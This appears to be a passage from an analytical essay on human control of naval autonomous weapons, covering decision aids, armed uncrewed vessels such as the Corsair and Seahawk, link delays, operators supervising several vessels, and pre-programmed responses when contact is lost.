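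The supporters' best evidence comes from older, rule-based aids, such as the TADMUS prototype and the program that faded less threatening aircraft. For aids that use machine learning, they have testimony such as Brooks's, and manufacturers' figures for how fast they can update a model, which don't measure crew performance. The critics rely on Patriot's use in 2003 and on laboratory studies of automation bias, neither of which involved a naval air-defence team.

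Both sides could be right about different aids. An aid should help if it replaces checks or gives a reason that takes two seconds to verify. A bare "hostile" label that arrives 11 seconds before the last chance to fire is much harder to defend as a help to human judgement, because nobody can examine it in that time. The label might still be safer than a written rule, which nobody can examine that quickly either. A navy could compare the two before the ship sails by running both on the same recorded traffic from the waters where it will operate, and counting the airliners and friendly jets each labels hostile.

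### Armed vessels with nobody aboard

US forces used drone boats in combat for the first time on 12 July 2026. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) reports that three 24-foot Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. Corsairs can operate autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). The military didn't say in its announcement which mode the boats used that day. The target couldn't move, so people could study it at length before launch.

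Other vessels have fired missiles under remote human control. *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (Amir, 2026) describes two launches from an uncrewed Saildrone vessel at the RIMPAC exercise. Defense Daily's *Saildrone And Lockheed Martin Test Fired Missiles Off USV During RIMPAC* (2026) reports that the Navy's remotely operated combat system, ARES, coordinated the launcher and that the USS *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group took part.

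In late September the same carrier group left San Diego for the Middle East with a 42-metre uncrewed vessel, the Seahawk. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) quotes the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao: "Imagine having more guns out there." The Navy hasn't disclosed what the vessel carries, so Cao may have been describing a hope rather than the Seahawk's current equipment.

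The Navy plans to buy 47 medium-sized uncrewed vessels by fiscal year 2031, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026). Gassler, a Navy official, testified to the Senate that the Navy had cancelled an earlier competition and would buy from a marketplace of companies' own designs. The Navy chose seven companies for tests at sea (U.S. Navy, 2026). Unless the Navy requires common controls, operators may have to learn how several companies' vessels are designed to respond when something fails.

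### Supervising over a link

A signal through a satellite in high orbit takes about a quarter of a second each way, and processing video takes longer. Suppose two seconds pass between an event near the boat and the arrival of an order, excluding the operator's thinking time. At 35 knots, a Corsair covers 36 metres in that time, about five times its length. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell found in 1963 that people working a remote arm with such delays moved it a little, then stopped and waited to see the result. A boat in waves can't always stop and wait, so its operator does better to use supervisory control, setting a route and letting the boat steer.

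The two-second link delay matters more in self-defence, and a small vessel also has less warning because its radar is lower. If the radar is 4 metres above the water instead of 16, a missile flying at 4 metres comes over the horizon at about 16 kilometres instead of 25. With the other assumptions of the earlier time budget, people have 32 seconds to deal with the slower missile and less than 2 to deal with the faster one. The link delay leaves 30 seconds for the slower missile and none for the faster one, so a remote operator could never veto a shot at the faster missile.

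But automatic fire is less necessary on an uncrewed vessel, where it protects equipment, whereas on a destroyer it may save some 300 people. Holding fire is therefore easier to justify when the track might be an airliner. This argument is weaker if the vessel is also protecting a crewed ship.

A few people aboard would remove the delay and could restart failed equipment, but they could not replace an operations room. With five hours on watch and ten off, each console needs three people, so a crew of six could keep only two consoles staffed.

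Navies also want each operator to supervise more vessels. According to MarineLink's column *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*, the old pattern was many operators for one uncrewed system, and every operator on a ship needs a bunk and food. In The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, a Korean shipbuilder and an American defence company report that they coordinated several vessels off California and practised responses to system failures while shore stations monitored the vessels. The demonstration lasted about three and a half hours and was not conducted under attack.

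In an earlier test off California, in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes such failures to faulty software, poor communication and human error. The reports don't establish whether one team was watching both boats, but a supervisor responsible for several vessels is likely to neglect the others when one develops a fault.

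The more vessels an operator supervises, the more often at least one will be out of contact. If each of ten boats is out of contact 5% of the time, and the outages are independent, at least one is out of contact about 40% of the time. An enemy who jams the link may cut off all ten at once, and the operator then has ten situations to catch up on when contact returns. Cummings and Mitchell's model of drone supervisors and St. John and colleagues' experiment with blank screens suggest that catching up would be slow. A list of what each boat did during the outage would probably help.

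### When the link fails

Somebody has to decide in advance what a vessel does without contact.

| Programmed response | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The vessel attacks nobody | Others may hit it or capture it |
| Go to a meeting point | The Navy may recover it | An enemy may follow it to other ships |
| Continue to a target that a person chose | Jamming doesn't prevent the attack | Nobody can call it off if circumstances change |
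| Defend itself automatically | The vessel may survive | Nobody can stop a mistaken shot |

Under the Pentagon's autonomy directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel that loses communications must not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. It may continue to a target already chosen, but circumstances may change before it arrives. A Corsair that loses contact 100 nautical miles from a port needs almost three hours to reach it at 35 knots. By then a ferry may have moored beside the target, or the governments may have agreed a ceasefire. The operator could set the approval to expire 30 minutes after the last contact, but the boat could then complete an attack only if it was within 17.5 nautical miles of the target when it lost contact.

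Any such limit gives the enemy an incentive to jam the link, because jamming then stops the attack. Without a limit, the attack continues despite the jamming, and humans can no longer veto it. Navies will be tempted to loosen the limits as jamming improves. Distance also makes a dependable link harder to maintain. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves on land in Ukraine, but that using them across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific would be different.

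He is quoted in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, whose title raises a further problem. The ship controlling an uncrewed vessel may sink even while the radio link works perfectly. Another ship can take over only if it has the right equipment and knows which orders the vessel is carrying out. Under the American rule for transferring authority, both headquarters acknowledge the change, which a sunk ship can't do. The group therefore has to name a successor beforehand and keep that ship informed of the vessel's orders.
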